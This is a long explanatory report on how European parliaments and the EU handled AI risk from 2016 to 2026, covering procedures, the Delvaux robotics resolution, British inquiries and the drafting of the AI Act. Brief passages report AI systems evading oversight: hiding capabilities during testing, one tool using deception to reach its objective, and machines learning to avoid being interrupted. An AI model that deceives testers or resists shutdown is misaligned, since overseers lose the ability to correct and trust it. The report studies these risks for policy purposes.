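# AI risk in European parliaments, 2016 to 2026

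## How European parliaments act on technology, and what they mean by AI risk

The House of Lords Library's working definition of artificial intelligence (AI) is the ability of computers to do tasks that normally require human intelligence. Since about 2016, elected politicians in Europe have debated whether AI creates dangers that existing law does not cover. The European Union responded with a general law, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). The United Kingdom, which left the EU in 2020, still had no law specific to AI when the Library briefed peers for a debate in January 2026. British regulators apply older laws and non-binding principles to each use of AI.

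The assemblies in this debate have very different powers. Depending on the procedure, a vote of the European Parliament can be one of the two approvals needed for a law covering 27 countries, or a statement with no legal force. At Westminster, a backbencher can introduce a bill that includes prison sentences but has almost no chance of passing. Judging how seriously politicians take AI therefore requires knowing which procedure they used.

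### How the EU makes a law

The European Parliament generally cannot propose laws. The EU treaties reserve that right for the European Commission, the EU's executive, with a few exceptions such as the rules for European elections. The Commission sends its proposal to the Parliament, which has 720 directly elected members (MEPs), and to the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states. The Parliament and the Council must then agree on an identical text.

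Most of the Parliament's work on a proposal happens in committee. MEPs sit in political groups that cross national lines, and one of these groups appoints the rapporteur, the MEP who drafts the Parliament's position and later negotiates for it. Each of the other groups appoints a shadow rapporteur to coordinate its amendments, according to the European Parliament's guide *The Ordinary Legislative Procedure*. The committee votes on the amendments and adopts a report. The plenary, meaning all MEPs, then decides by a simple majority of the votes cast. If the Council accepts the Parliament's text, the law passes at this first reading. Otherwise there is a second reading with deadlines, where the Parliament needs 361 votes, an absolute majority of its members, to amend or reject the Council's version.

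In practice, the Parliament and the Council usually settle the text in trilogues, closed meetings between their negotiators and the Commission's, rather than exchanging formal positions until one gives way. The treaties do not mention trilogues, which began as an informal habit in the 1990s. *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025), a briefing from the Parliament's research service, counts 973 such meetings in the 2019–24 term. In that term, 86% of laws passed at first reading and the rest at an early second reading, where the Parliament approves what the Council has adopted.

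Before talks start, the Parliament's negotiators need a mandate, which is usually the committee's report. The committee decides to negotiate, the decision is read out in plenary, and a tenth of MEPs can demand a vote on it. In 2019–24 committees adopted 187 mandates this way. Opponents challenged 20 of them in plenary and lost every time. The negotiators then work through a document with four columns, three for the institutions' positions and one for the compromise. Once they have a deal, the committee and the plenary vote on it. MEPs may still table amendments, but any amendment that passes sends the text back to the Council and puts the deal at risk.

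MEPs who want to change a law have the best chance in committee, before Parliament fixes its negotiating mandate. By the final vote, they can do little more than accept or reject the text. The trilogues in between are the hardest part of the process to study. Negotiators must report back to their committee after each one, but the EU's court has found that these reports do not make up for the lack of minutes. Public votes show what Parliament asked for and what it accepted, but to learn how the bargaining went, outsiders depend largely on leaked drafts and what participants choose to disclose.

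National parliaments can object to a pending EU proposal on the ground that the matter belongs at national level. These objections have seldom changed much. The European Parliament (2025) noted that the third set large enough to force a review, 14 opinions from parliaments in 11 member states, had no effect. An EU regulation such as the AI Act applies directly in every member state once adopted, and no national parliament can amend it. National parliaments can still pass supporting legislation, for instance to name the enforcing authorities and set penalties, and press their ministers on how they vote in the Council when the EU revises the law.

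The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe belongs to a different organisation, a human-rights body of 46 states that includes the United Kingdom. National parliaments send some of their own members to sit in the Assembly in Strasbourg. It cannot pass laws, but it adopts resolutions and recommendations and gives opinions on draft treaties. Once adopted, the treaties bind only the states that ratify them.

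### Why an own-initiative resolution binds nobody

A European Parliament committee can write a report on any subject within its remit without waiting for the Commission, and the plenary can adopt it as an own-initiative resolution. According to a glossary in *Understanding Parliament to the letter*, carried by the Lithuanian site L24, such reports serve to raise awareness or express an opinion. The resolutions have no legal force because they lack the Commission proposal and Council agreement that an EU law needs.

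In some resolutions, the European Parliament formally asks the Commission to propose a law, as Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU allows. The Commission has promised to report within three months on what it will do about each request, but it has no duty to grant one. The Parliament has complained that most of the requests it made from 2011 on had led to no appropriate proposal by 2019. So although a resolution on AI is good evidence of what a majority of MEPs thought at the time, it is only weak evidence that a law would follow.

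### The tools of the UK Parliament

In the UK the government controls most of the parliamentary timetable and ministers introduce almost all legislation, so other members have to use the time that remains. In October 2026 Lord Nagaraju, a Labour peer, asked whether the House of Lords might try out a regular slot for questions on AI, given how quickly the technology is changing. The reply was that the responsible committee had no such plans and that existing procedures were flexible enough (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

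The most thorough of those procedures is the select committee inquiry. A committee of British MPs, with up to 11 members if it is a Commons committee that shadows a department, chooses a subject, collects written evidence, questions witnesses and publishes a report. The government usually has 60 days to reply, according to UK Parliament's *Select Committees*, and it is free to reject every recommendation. Press coverage can present one committee's report as the view of Parliament as a whole. When the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law in September 2026, The News International ran the headline *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026).

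Westminster Hall debates take place in a second, smaller chamber of the House of Commons, where backbenchers raise an issue and a minister replies. The motion must be neutral and cannot be amended, and MPs cannot vote in the room (UK Parliament, *Westminster Hall debates*), so these debates can decide little. In the debate on AI safety of 10 December 2025, several MPs from different parties asked for an AI bill, some in speeches limited to three minutes (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered that the government does not speculate on legislation. The MPs then agreed, without a vote, to the motion "That this House has considered AI safety."

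The House of Lords has a close equivalent, the question for short debate. A peer puts a question to the government, others speak on it for about an hour, and a minister responds. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath used one on 29 January 2026 to ask about an international moratorium on superintelligent AI.

A private member's bill is a bill from an MP or peer who is not a minister. MPs can introduce one in the Commons in three ways. Twenty MPs win the right in a lottery at the start of each session, and their bills get priority on the 13 Fridays set aside for private members' bills. Any MP may also present a bill without debate. Under the ten minute rule, an MP speaks for up to ten minutes in favour of introducing a bill, and one opponent may speak against it for the same time. The bill does not need a full text at this stage. Much of the slot's appeal is that it comes at a busy hour, after question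 time on a Tuesday or Wednesday. The Hansard Society, a research charity that studies Parliament, describes ten minute rule bills in *What is a Ballot Bill?* as policy aims that MPs put into legislative language to get the slot.

Few of these bills become law. The Institute for Government's *Private members' bills* counts 110 successes among more than 2,500 bills between 2010 and 2024, about one in 23. Only five of the 110 were ten minute rule bills. An opponent can block a bill on a Friday by talking until the debate runs out of time, because speeches have no time limit and it takes 100 MPs to force a decision. A bill that needs public money also requires a resolution that only the government can move.

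There is still a case for taking private members' bills seriously. Parliament used them in the 1960s to legalise abortion and decriminalise homosexuality in England and Wales. In 2018, after one MP blocked a private member's bill against "upskirting", the government brought in its own law. Dixon and Griffiths (2024), who compared Westminster with the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, distinguish bills with a "functional" role, which is to become law, from those with an "expressive" one. Westminster's bills lean towards the expressive role. This matters for AI because the British bill to ban superintelligence is a private member's bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced under the ten minute rule on 8 September 2026.

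### Four things politicians call AI risk

In these procedures "AI risk" can refer to at least four different problems, and a single speech may run through all of them.

An unsafe product harms people because it works badly or because nobody tested it for the way people use it. In the Westminster Hall debate, the Liberal Democrat MP Danny Chambers gave the example of chatbots that advise people with eating disorders on how to lose more weight.

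A system that works as its owner intends can still violate people's rights, for instance by profiling them without their consent. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, has introduced the *Personal Data (Digital Twins) Bill* (2026) to regulate software that models a person's preferences or behaviour and set out that person's rights over the data.

Misuse means using a capable system for a harmful purpose, such as fraud or a cyberattack. Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP who opened the Westminster Hall debate, cited a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude, a model made by the US company Anthropic, to attack about 30 targets. He said the AI did 80% to 90% of the work.

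Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer, raised the subject with the government in a debate on 8 January 2026. He quoted a warning by the head of the security service MI5 about autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

For that debate, the House of Lords Library described two routes to loss of control. In the passive route, people stop supervising a system properly because it is too fast or complex to follow, or because they trust it too much. In the active route, the system undermines supervision, for example by hiding what it can do when people test it. It might do this because someone designed it to, or because of misalignment, where its behaviour conflicts with what its developers intended. The Library reported that experts disagreed on when,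 if ever, the active route would become a significant danger. By September, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, had described disclosures of unprompted behaviour by AI models, including one case of a tool that used deception to reach its objective.

The four problems call for different laws. Safety testing before sale helps against bad products, and a right to complain or to see one's data helps against profiling. Neither does much against a hostile state with a capable model. To prevent loss of control, some politicians want to limit what companies may build, which is far more intrusive. The AI Act mostly sorts uses of AI into classes by the risk they pose to safety and rights, with separate duties for the most capable models. Narayan told MPs that the vast majority of AI should be regulated "at the point of use". That is a reasonable approach to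 bad products and profiling, but a much weaker one to loss of control, where the harm could begin before anyone has put the system to use.

Politicians also disagree about which of these problems deserves priority. In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, the AI Security Institute. Shockat Adam, an independent MP, complained that this moved attention away from bias and discrimination towards crime and national security. Mohamed had narrowly defined the subject of the Westminster Hall debate as AI that could directly harm or kill people, but his colleagues went on to discuss homework, bank scams and sign language. An increase in parliamentary speeches on "AI risk" therefore does not by itself show rising concern about any one of the four problems.

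### Frontier models and superintelligence

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so a frontier model of 2023 is an ordinary one in 2026. EU law instead uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for a model that can do many different tasks and that companies can build into many products. "Systemic risk" is the danger of large-scale harm specific to the most capable of these models. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models.

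Superintelligence means AI that would far exceed the best human abilities in nearly every field. Parliaments use variations of this definition. The House of Lords Library describes superintelligence as a hypothetical AI that could outcompete humans in all cognitive tasks. In the Lords debate of 29 January 2026, Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, preferred a Google DeepMind scale that ranks AI in five levels against human abilities (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI Debate*, 2026).

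Others define superintelligence by its danger, not its ability. An amendment by Sobel on an AI "kill switch" covers systems that can compromise national security on their own and escape human oversight, according to *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* by ControlAI, a non-profit organisation that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Sobel's bill takes a similar approach to the amendment. Unlike a definition based on ability, one based on danger doesn't need an agreed way to measure intelligence, but a regulator would have to judge whether a system could escape control before it had done so.

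### What political interest costs

Politicians can show interest in AI risk in several ways, and those that take more effort are better evidence of their priorities. The table ranks five of these ways from least to most effort.

| Form | What it takes | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on a letter or motion | A name | The public record |
| Speech | Preparation and a place in a debate | A minister may have to answer |
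| Resolution | A majority for an agreed position | The official view of the chamber |
| Amendment | Legal wording, and votes to carry it | The text of a law |
| Binding law | Agreement of every body that must adopt it | What companies and authorities must do |

The evidence for the bottom of the ranking comes partly from politicians. MPs can sign early day motions, which are motions for debate with no fixed date, and very few are ever debated. The Labour MP Derek Twigg explains in *Why I don’t sign EDMs* that he declines to sign any because it takes "virtually no effort", while questions, debates and amendments take a good deal. A motion for a moratorium on new AI data centres had 20 signatures, 18 of them from a single day (UK Parliament, 2026). Letters work in much the same way. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and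 peers asked Andy Burnham, the prime minister, to back Sobel's ban, and the government declined. However, a member of the governing party who signs against the government's line risks more than an opposition member does.

A speech takes time and puts a politician's reasoning on record, where opponents can find it. Campaign groups can make speeches easier to give. Mohamed thanked two people from PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI, for helping him prepare, and Lord Hunt thanked ControlAI for its support.

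In this ranking, a resolution must take a position. The European Parliament's own-initiative resolutions do, and each contested paragraph needs a majority. The Westminster Hall motion on AI safety took no position, so it counts as a set of speeches despite its formal wording. A ten minute rule bill is also closer to a speech than to a law until the Commons allots time to debate it.

A politician who tables an amendment has to say exactly who must do what, and colleagues have to vote for or against that wording. Tabling an amendment is still much easier than getting it passed. In the EU, an amendment adopted in committee can be dropped in trilogue, where the Parliament's negotiators may trade it for something they want more.

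Binding law is the most demanding form of parliamentary action because it also places burdens on others. Companies have to comply and will lobby against provisions they dislike, governments have to fund enforcement, and the politicians who voted for the law have to answer for its effects. A later majority can also postpone or weaken a duty before it takes effect.

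## 2016 to 2022: robots, liability and ethics

When European parliaments first took up artificial intelligence, they mostly discussed physical machines, such as driverless cars, surgical robots and robots that look after old people. Their main legal question was who pays when one of these machines injures somebody. The European Parliament's legal affairs committee set up a working group on robots in 2015, and the House of Commons science and technology committee opened an inquiry into artificial intelligence in March 2016.

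### The Delvaux report

The working group delivered a draft on 31 May 2016, according to the European Parliament's *European civil law rules in robotics*, a study for the committee. The rapporteur was Mady Delvaux, a socialist MEP from Luxembourg. Her committee's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) followed in January, and the plenary adopted the final text, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), on 16 February. The resolution formally asked the Commission to propose a directive on civil liability.

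MEPs began with liability because they expected robots to cause harm that existing law would not cover. Under the EU's 1985 directive on defective products, an injured person has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. A robot that learns from its own experience could hurt someone in a way that its maker neither built in nor could have foreseen. There might then be no defect, and nobody might have been careless. The resolution gave the Commission two approaches to choose from. Under strict liability, the victim would only have to prove the harm and show that the robot's malfunction caused it. Under a risk management approach, the person who had been able to reduce the risk would be liable, even if they had not been careless.

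MEPs also wanted to make sure that someone could pay for damage caused by robots. They suggested compulsory insurance, as for cars, but it would take account of everyone in the chain of responsibility, not only a driver's mistakes. A compensation fund would cover uninsured damage. Manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who paid into the fund might get limited liability. Each robot would have a number in an EU register, so that anyone dealing with it could look up its fund and the limits of its cover.

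The report became famous for the last of the six options. This was to create, "in the long run", a legal status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots as "electronic persons", responsible for making good the damage they cause. Companies are already legal persons that can own money and be ordered to pay damages. An electronic person would presumably have paid its victims out of insurance or a fund. But the resolution did not explain how this would work, and it said elsewhere that for the time being responsibility must lie with a human.

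Only one of the resolution's 35 recitals, the statements that introduce and justify the text, concerns superintelligence. It says that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term. Delvaux's draft of May 2016 said this could happen within a few decades and warned that, without preparation, people might lose the ability to control their own creation and perhaps to ensure the survival of the species. MEPs had removed this warning by the time of the vote.

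In the adopted text, MEPs still said that humans should have control over intelligent machines "at all times", and they called for research into long-term risks. An annex contains a model licence under which designers should build in "kill switches", and a voluntary code under which engineers should make a robot's actions reversible. These ideas clearly concern loss of control, but MEPs attached no penalty to any of them. Their request for a directive was about compensation, which is available only after an accident and only if someone remains who can be sued.

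The European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, the official file on the procedure, records 451 votes for, 138 against and 20 abstentions. Such a request needed an absolute majority, which was then 376 votes. On the day of the vote, the centre-right EPP Group's *AI* (2017) called the European Parliament the first parliament to debate robotics and AI, although the Commons committee had published its own report four months earlier.

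### The experts' letter and the Commission's answer

Carlos Moedas, the commissioner for research, had welcomed Delvaux's work as a crucial report that showed the need for a coherent European approach, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics*. EUbusiness noted before the vote that the Commission could still refuse the request, as long as it gave reasons.

While the Commission was preparing its first strategy on AI, opponents of electronic personality organised. Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois, wrote an open letter against it in March 2018, according to the RENFORCE Blog (2018). She had already argued against making robots legal persons in her 2016 study for the legal affairs committee. In her call for signatures, reproduced in SIDO Lyon's *AI and Robotics*, she says she modelled the letter on one by Elon Musk. In April Euronews (2018)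 counted more than 150 signatories from robotics, law, medicine and ethics, and UP' Magazine later counted 220.

The signatories said that MEPs had overestimated what robots could do. The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction* quotes their charge that the resolution rested on "a superficial understanding" of how unpredictable robots are and how much they teach themselves. The signatories also argued that no existing model of legal personhood fits robots. A robot with the legal status of a human would hold human rights, such as the right to dignity or to pay. If it had the status of a company instead, it would need humans to represent and direct it, and those humans could be held liable in its place.

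The letter was somewhat unfair to the resolution, in which Parliament only asked the Commission to explore electronic personality along with five other ideas. But the letter's legal argument is strong, and the resolution gave grounds for suspicion because it combined electronic personality with a cap on liability for those who pay into a fund. Together, these could have let manufacturers avoid responsibility for badly designed products by paying into the fund.

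The Commission readily sided with the experts. In March 2018 it invited applications for two expert groups, one on AI and one on liability and new technologies (European Commission (2018)). Its April 2018 strategy did not take up electronic personality, and the next year the liability group concluded that machines do not need it, because existing people or organisations can and should answer for any harm the machines cause. The AI group published draft ethics guidelines in December 2018, as the European University Association reported at the time. The directive that Parliament had requested never came. The AI Liability Directive that the Commission proposed in 2022 and later withdrew rested on a different, narrower idea.

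### Two British inquiries

The Commons committee began its inquiry after the government failed to produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. It collected 67 written submissions, heard 12 witnesses and visited the London company Google DeepMind.

MPs also raised the fear that people could lose control of AI. In the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), the chair, Nicola Blackwood, opened with Elon Musk's remark that developing AI was like "summoning the demon". Jim Dowd, a Labour MP, asked whether the public feared an entity "that we may not be able to control". Nick Jennings, speaking for a Royal Society working group, said that general AI was an extremely long way away. Later in the session, Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, summarised surveys of AI researchers. The average expert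 thought there was a 50% chance of human-level AI in almost all domains by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10% chance of it in the 2020s.

Cotton-Barratt thought it was too early for legislators to settle the long-term questions, and he did not ask for a law on the subject. He advised them to write rules that would still work if the technology improved radically. This was good advice, but lawmakers largely ignored it. Five years later the Commission drafted the AI Act around specific uses of AI, which left no obvious place for general-purpose models.

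The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's report *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) has one paragraph on general AI. It notes that nobody has built such a system, that experts disagree about whether anyone can, and that Stephen Hawking and others warned against dismissing the idea as science fiction. Another paragraph describes DeepMind's work with Oxford academics on a kill switch, code that lets people interrupt an AI system without the system learning to avoid the interruption. The report treats this as part of the wider problem of verifying that software which keeps changing still does what its makers intended. It gives more space to bias, privacy and opaque decisions.

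On regulation, the committee concluded that it was "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations for this nascent field". Some industry witnesses had asked for a clear legal framework, while others, such as the trade body techUK, had warned that early rules could stifle innovation. The committee instead recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. Its tasks would have included advising the government on "any regulation required on limits to its progression". Taken literally, the committee was proposing to consider limits on AI development itself, an idea that became prominent at Westminster only years later. The government replied in January 2017 and never created the commission in that form. It announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation later that year.

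The House of Lords appointed its own Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in June 2017, with 13 members and the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones as chairman. Its report, *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, appeared in April 2018 and was firmer than the Commons report on both questions. It said that "blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate" and that existing regulators should handle AI in their own sectors. Several witnesses had called for immediate regulation, but few could say what it should contain. One witness argued that if the law covered only "AI", companies would stop using the label.

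The peers said they had discussed superintelligence, meaning machines that far surpass human abilities, but believed the real risks to be "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". Their chapter on risk covers legal liability, criminal misuse and autonomous weapons. They asked the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, whether existing law dealt adequately with liability. They also proposed five ethical principles. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Can we build AI that doesn’t turn on us?* (2018) singled out the principle that nobody should ever give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people. That principle reads like a rule against loss of control, but it was part of a voluntary code with no means of enforcement.

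Within a day, the Entrepreneurs Network, a British think tank, objected that the committee had set aside superintelligence, the danger that Hawking had warned about. The peers seem to have mostly agreed with one another. When the Lords debated the report in November 2018, Clement-Jones praised the committee's "high degree of unanimity" (Hansard (2018)). In fairness to them, the systems of 2018 were narrow, and the committee, which had taken evidence on hospital data and job losses, had plenty of immediate problems to report on. Clement-Jones has since become more worried. In Lord Fairfax's debate of January 2026, he spoke as a signatory of AI Red Lines, an appeal for international limits on AI (Hansard's *AI Systems* (2026)).

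### France and Germany

In September 2017 the French prime minister, Édouard Philippe, asked Cédric Villani to propose a national AI strategy. Villani, a mathematician and Fields Medal winner, had just won a seat in the National Assembly for President Emmanuel Macron's party. He worked for six months with a small team of researchers and officials, interviewed several hundred people and ran an online consultation. Although Villani was a deputy, his report, *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence* (March 2018), was closer to a government strategy paper than to a parliamentary committee report.

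Villani feared that France and Europe would end up dependent on American and Chinese companies. He wanted the state to concentrate on health, transport, the environment, and defence and security, to open up more data, and to double the starting salaries of public researchers. Macron promised €1.5 billion for AI the day after the report was published. Villani did not call for a general AI law, but he recommended experts who could audit algorithms, assessments of whether a system discriminates, and a national ethics committee. A section on how to stay in control covers predictive policing and autonomous weapons, where he worried that officials or soldiers would hand their decisions to a machine. None of the recommendations addresses the possibility that a machine might resist correction.

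The German Bundestag chose a slower and broader method. In June 2018 it set up a study commission (*Enquete-Kommission*), a body in which members of parliament and outside experts vote on a joint report. This one had 19 of each, and the Social Democrat Daniela Kolbe chaired it. It split into six project groups, on the economy, the state, health, work and education, mobility, and the media, and held most of its meetings in private.

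The final report, from autumn 2020, runs to about 800 pages and includes many dissenting opinions. Members agreed that AI should serve people, that Europe should develop its own approach, distinct from the American and Chinese ones, and that rules should be stricter for riskier applications. None of the six groups had superintelligence or loss of control as its subject. This was almost inevitable, because each group covered a sector and these risks cut across all of them.

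### The resolutions of October 2020 and the AIDA committee

By 2020 the European Parliament had a better chance of getting a law. Ursula von der Leyen, who became president of the Commission in December 2019, had promised legislation on AI and said the Commission would answer Parliament's formal requests with legislative proposals. On 20 October 2020 MEPs adopted three resolutions, two of which included a complete draft regulation.

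The first, by the Spanish socialist Ibán García del Blanco, dealt with ethics and passed by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions. Its draft law set binding rules for "high-risk" AI, which it defined by the sector, the use and the severity of the possible harm. Developers would have to limit bias, explain their systems and allow human oversight at any time. People would also have to be able to regain full control when needed, including by altering or halting the technology. This went well beyond the kill switches of 2017, because it would have been a legal duty. National authorities would check compliance and could issue a European certificate of ethical compliance.

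Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, wrote the resolution on liability, which passed by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. Under his draft, operators of high-risk AI systems would be strictly liable for the harm those systems cause and would need insurance. Compensation would be capped at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property and some other losses. Operators of all other AI systems would be liable unless they could show that they were not at fault. Voss's text also responded to the controversy over Delvaux's report by stating that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience.

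The third resolution, by the French liberal Stéphane Séjourné, concerned intellectual property and passed by 612 votes to 66, with 12 abstentions. It distinguished between works that people make with the help of AI and works that AI generates on its own. It rejected legal personality for AI, so only humans could hold the rights. This was the second resolution that day to rule out electronic personality, which had been an official option less than four years earlier.

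The Parliament had also created a special committee on artificial intelligence in a digital age (AIDA) in June 2020. The Romanian liberal Dragoş Tudorache chaired its 33 members, and Voss was rapporteur. A special committee holds hearings and writes a report but does not amend legislation. The plenary adopted AIDA's conclusions on 3 May 2022, by 495 votes to 34 with 102 abstentions, a year after the Commission proposed the AI Act.

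AIDA's resolution, which came six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, is largely about competition. It says the EU has fallen behind in the race for AI leadership and should try to set global standards while it still can. It supports regulating each use of AI in proportion to its risk, rather than regulating the technology as such, and warns about mass surveillance, especially by authoritarian states.

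### What reached the AI Act

The table follows the main proposals of 2017 and 2020 into the AI Act as adopted in 2024.

| Proposal | Year | Result in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter duties for high-risk AI | 2020 | Adopted, with a list of high-risk uses |
| Human control and a way to stop the machine | 2017, 2020 | Adopted for high-risk systems |
| A "black box" that records what the machine does | 2017 | Adopted as automatic logs for high-risk systems |
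| Robots that people can recognise as robots | 2017 | Adopted as a duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI |
| An EU register of advanced robots | 2017 | Changed into a database of high-risk systems |
| An EU agency for robotics and AI | 2017 | Replaced by the AI Office, inside the Commission |
| A certificate of ethical compliance | 2020 | Replaced by ordinary EU product conformity rules |
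| Strict liability and compulsory insurance | 2017, 2020 | Dropped |
| Electronic personality | 2017 | Dropped |

Parliament deserves only part of the credit for the proposals that survived. The Commission had its own experts, whose final guidelines of 2019 listed human oversight first among seven requirements. Its white paper of February 2020 proposed special rules for high-risk AI eight months before García del Blanco's resolution. The Commission did cite the October resolutions when it presented the AI Act, and by then the two institutions wanted much the same law. The Act included none of the liability rules that Parliament had twice requested by large majorities.

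The rule on stopping a machine only partly addressed loss of control. A high-risk system had to let a human overseer interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". This suited a factory robot or a program that sorts job applications, where the main danger is that nobody is paying attention. But it assumed that the system would stop when someone pressed the button, a problem researchers at DeepMind and Oxford had been working on in 2016. The duty also depended on a system's purpose, so a very capable model with no high-risk purpose fell outside it, however hard it might be to control.

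## April 2021 to June 2023: the AI Act and the arrival of ChatGPT

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Under the proposal, a company's duties depended much more on the intended use of its AI system than on what the system could do. This approach suited most of the AI on sale at the time, but not systems that could do almost any task involving text, and legislators needed two years to agree among themselves on how to deal with those.

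### The Commission's proposal

The Commission considered several degrees of regulation, from a voluntary label to mandatory requirements for all AI, and settled on strict rules for dangerous uses and voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. Its consultation drew 1,215 contributions, and most respondents supported sorting AI by risk. The Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*, which introduces the proposal, names three levels of risk: unacceptable, high, and "low or minimal". In its publicity, the Commission split the lowest level in two, producing the four classes most people now associate with the AI Act.

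The Commission wanted to ban a few uses of AI whose risk it considered unacceptable. Nobody would be allowed to sell a system that manipulates people subliminally, or exploits the vulnerability of children or disabled people, in a way likely to harm them. Public authorities could not give citizens a "social score" that led to unfair treatment. The police could not use live facial recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding a missing child or preventing a terrorist attack.

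A system could count as high-risk in two ways. It could be a safety component of a product that already needed outside certification, such as a lift or a medical device, or its use could be listed in Annex III of the proposal. The annex named particular uses, such as marking exams or examining asylum applications, in eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, policing, migration and border control, and the courts. The Commission could later add uses within these areas by itself, but adding a ninth area would need a new law.

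The proposal required only transparency for limited-risk systems. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission proposes first ever legal framework to regulate AI* reproduces the Commission's examples: people should know when they are dealing with a chatbot, while spam filters and AI in video games pose minimal risk and need no new rules. The Commission expected the vast majority of systems to be minimal-risk.

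This approach came from EU product safety law, under which a manufacturer checks a product against legal requirements before selling it, and the requirements depend on the product's "intended purpose". For example, EU law regulates lifts but largely not the steel in them, because steel is dangerous only in certain uses. Companies therefore bear costs only where harm is plausible, but officials have to name the dangerous uses in advance. The Commission chose uses whose risks had "already materialised" or probably would soon, and in 2021 few officials would have said this about the risk of people losing control of an AI system.

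The proposal did contain one idea that bears directly on loss of control. Recital 48 states that, where appropriate, a high-risk system should have built-in constraints that it cannot override and should respond to its human operator. But a recital creates no duties, and this one applied only to systems already classed as high-risk.

### A CV-screening tool and a chatbot

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applications. The software does not manipulate applicants, give them a social score or identify them by their faces, so it is not banned. But it is high-risk, because Annex III lists systems for "screening or filtering applications". The Commission included such tools on the grounds that they affect people's livelihoods and may continue old patterns of discrimination, for example against women or older workers.

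Before selling the tool, the company would have to take these steps:

1. Identify the risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them.
2. Check the training data for errors and bias. If the employer mostly hired men in the past, a tool trained on those decisions may learn to prefer men.
3. Write technical documentation and build in automatic logs.
4. Tell employers how accurate the tool is and how it performs for different groups of people.
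5. Design it so that a recruiter can understand, ignore or reverse its rankings.
6. Test its accuracy and protect it against tampering.
7. Carry out a conformity assessment, which the company may do itself, and enter the tool in a public EU database.

After the sale, the company would have to monitor the tool and report serious incidents. Breaking the rules on training data could cost it up to €30 million or 6% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. If the same company used similar software to filter its customers' spam, it would have none of these duties.

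Suppose a recruiter pastes 50 CVs into a general chatbot and asks for the best five. The applicants face the same danger of discrimination, but the chatbot's maker did not intend it for recruitment or any other specific use. Under the 2021 proposal, the maker only had to ensure that people knew they were talking to a machine. Nobody had clearly put a CV-screening system on the market, so it was doubtful whether anyone had to check the training data.

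A start-up that built a recruitment product on the chatbot's underlying model would have had the opposite problem. It would clearly have been the provider of a high-risk system, with the full set of duties, but it would have had to account for training data it had never seen and correct flaws in a model it could not alter.

The Commission could have anticipated this, because OpenAI had released GPT-3, a model that could write, translate and answer questions, in June 2020, ten months before the proposal. The Commission nevertheless described its definition of AI as "future-proof".

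### General-purpose AI in the Council

The governments in the Council dealt with the problem first. In November 2021 Slovenia held the Council's presidency, which rotates among the member states every six months and drafts the Council's compromises. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021) proposed a new Article 52a, under which general-purpose AI systems had no intended purpose and so triggered none of the Act's requirements. All the duties would fall on whoever turned such a system into a high-risk product. Only a recital said that the developers of the original system "should cooperate, as appropriate". The draft Act's first provision on general-purpose AI was therefore an exemption, although it arguably just spelled out what the Commission's proposal already implied.

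Researchers and campaigners were pressing for the opposite. In August 2021 a large group at Stanford University introduced the term "foundation model" for a model that others adapt to many tasks, and pointed out that everything built on such a model inherits its defects. That month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, urged the EU to cover general-purpose systems. More than 100 civil society organisations issued a joint statement on the AI Act that November, but they concentrated on bans, discrimination and rights of redress. It is hard to tell how much influence any of them had on the Council, because its working parties meet in private.

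France took over the presidency in January 2022 and reversed the Slovenian position. It replaced Article 52a with Articles 4a to 4c in the Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022), dated 13 May. Under the new articles, a general-purpose system that "may be used" for a high-risk purpose would have to meet requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, instructions, accuracy and cybersecurity. The digital policy group Open Future called these "a subset of the value chain obligations" in *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022). France left out other requirements, including automatic logs and human oversight.

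France also created two large exceptions. Small and medium-sized companies were exempt, although a company with fewer than 250 employees can release a very capable model. A provider could also avoid the duties by excluding high-risk uses in its instructions. It had to do this in good faith, and the exclusion did not count if the provider had good reason to expect misuse. The provider of a public chatbot would nearly always have such a reason, so courts might have spent years deciding whether the exception had any effect.

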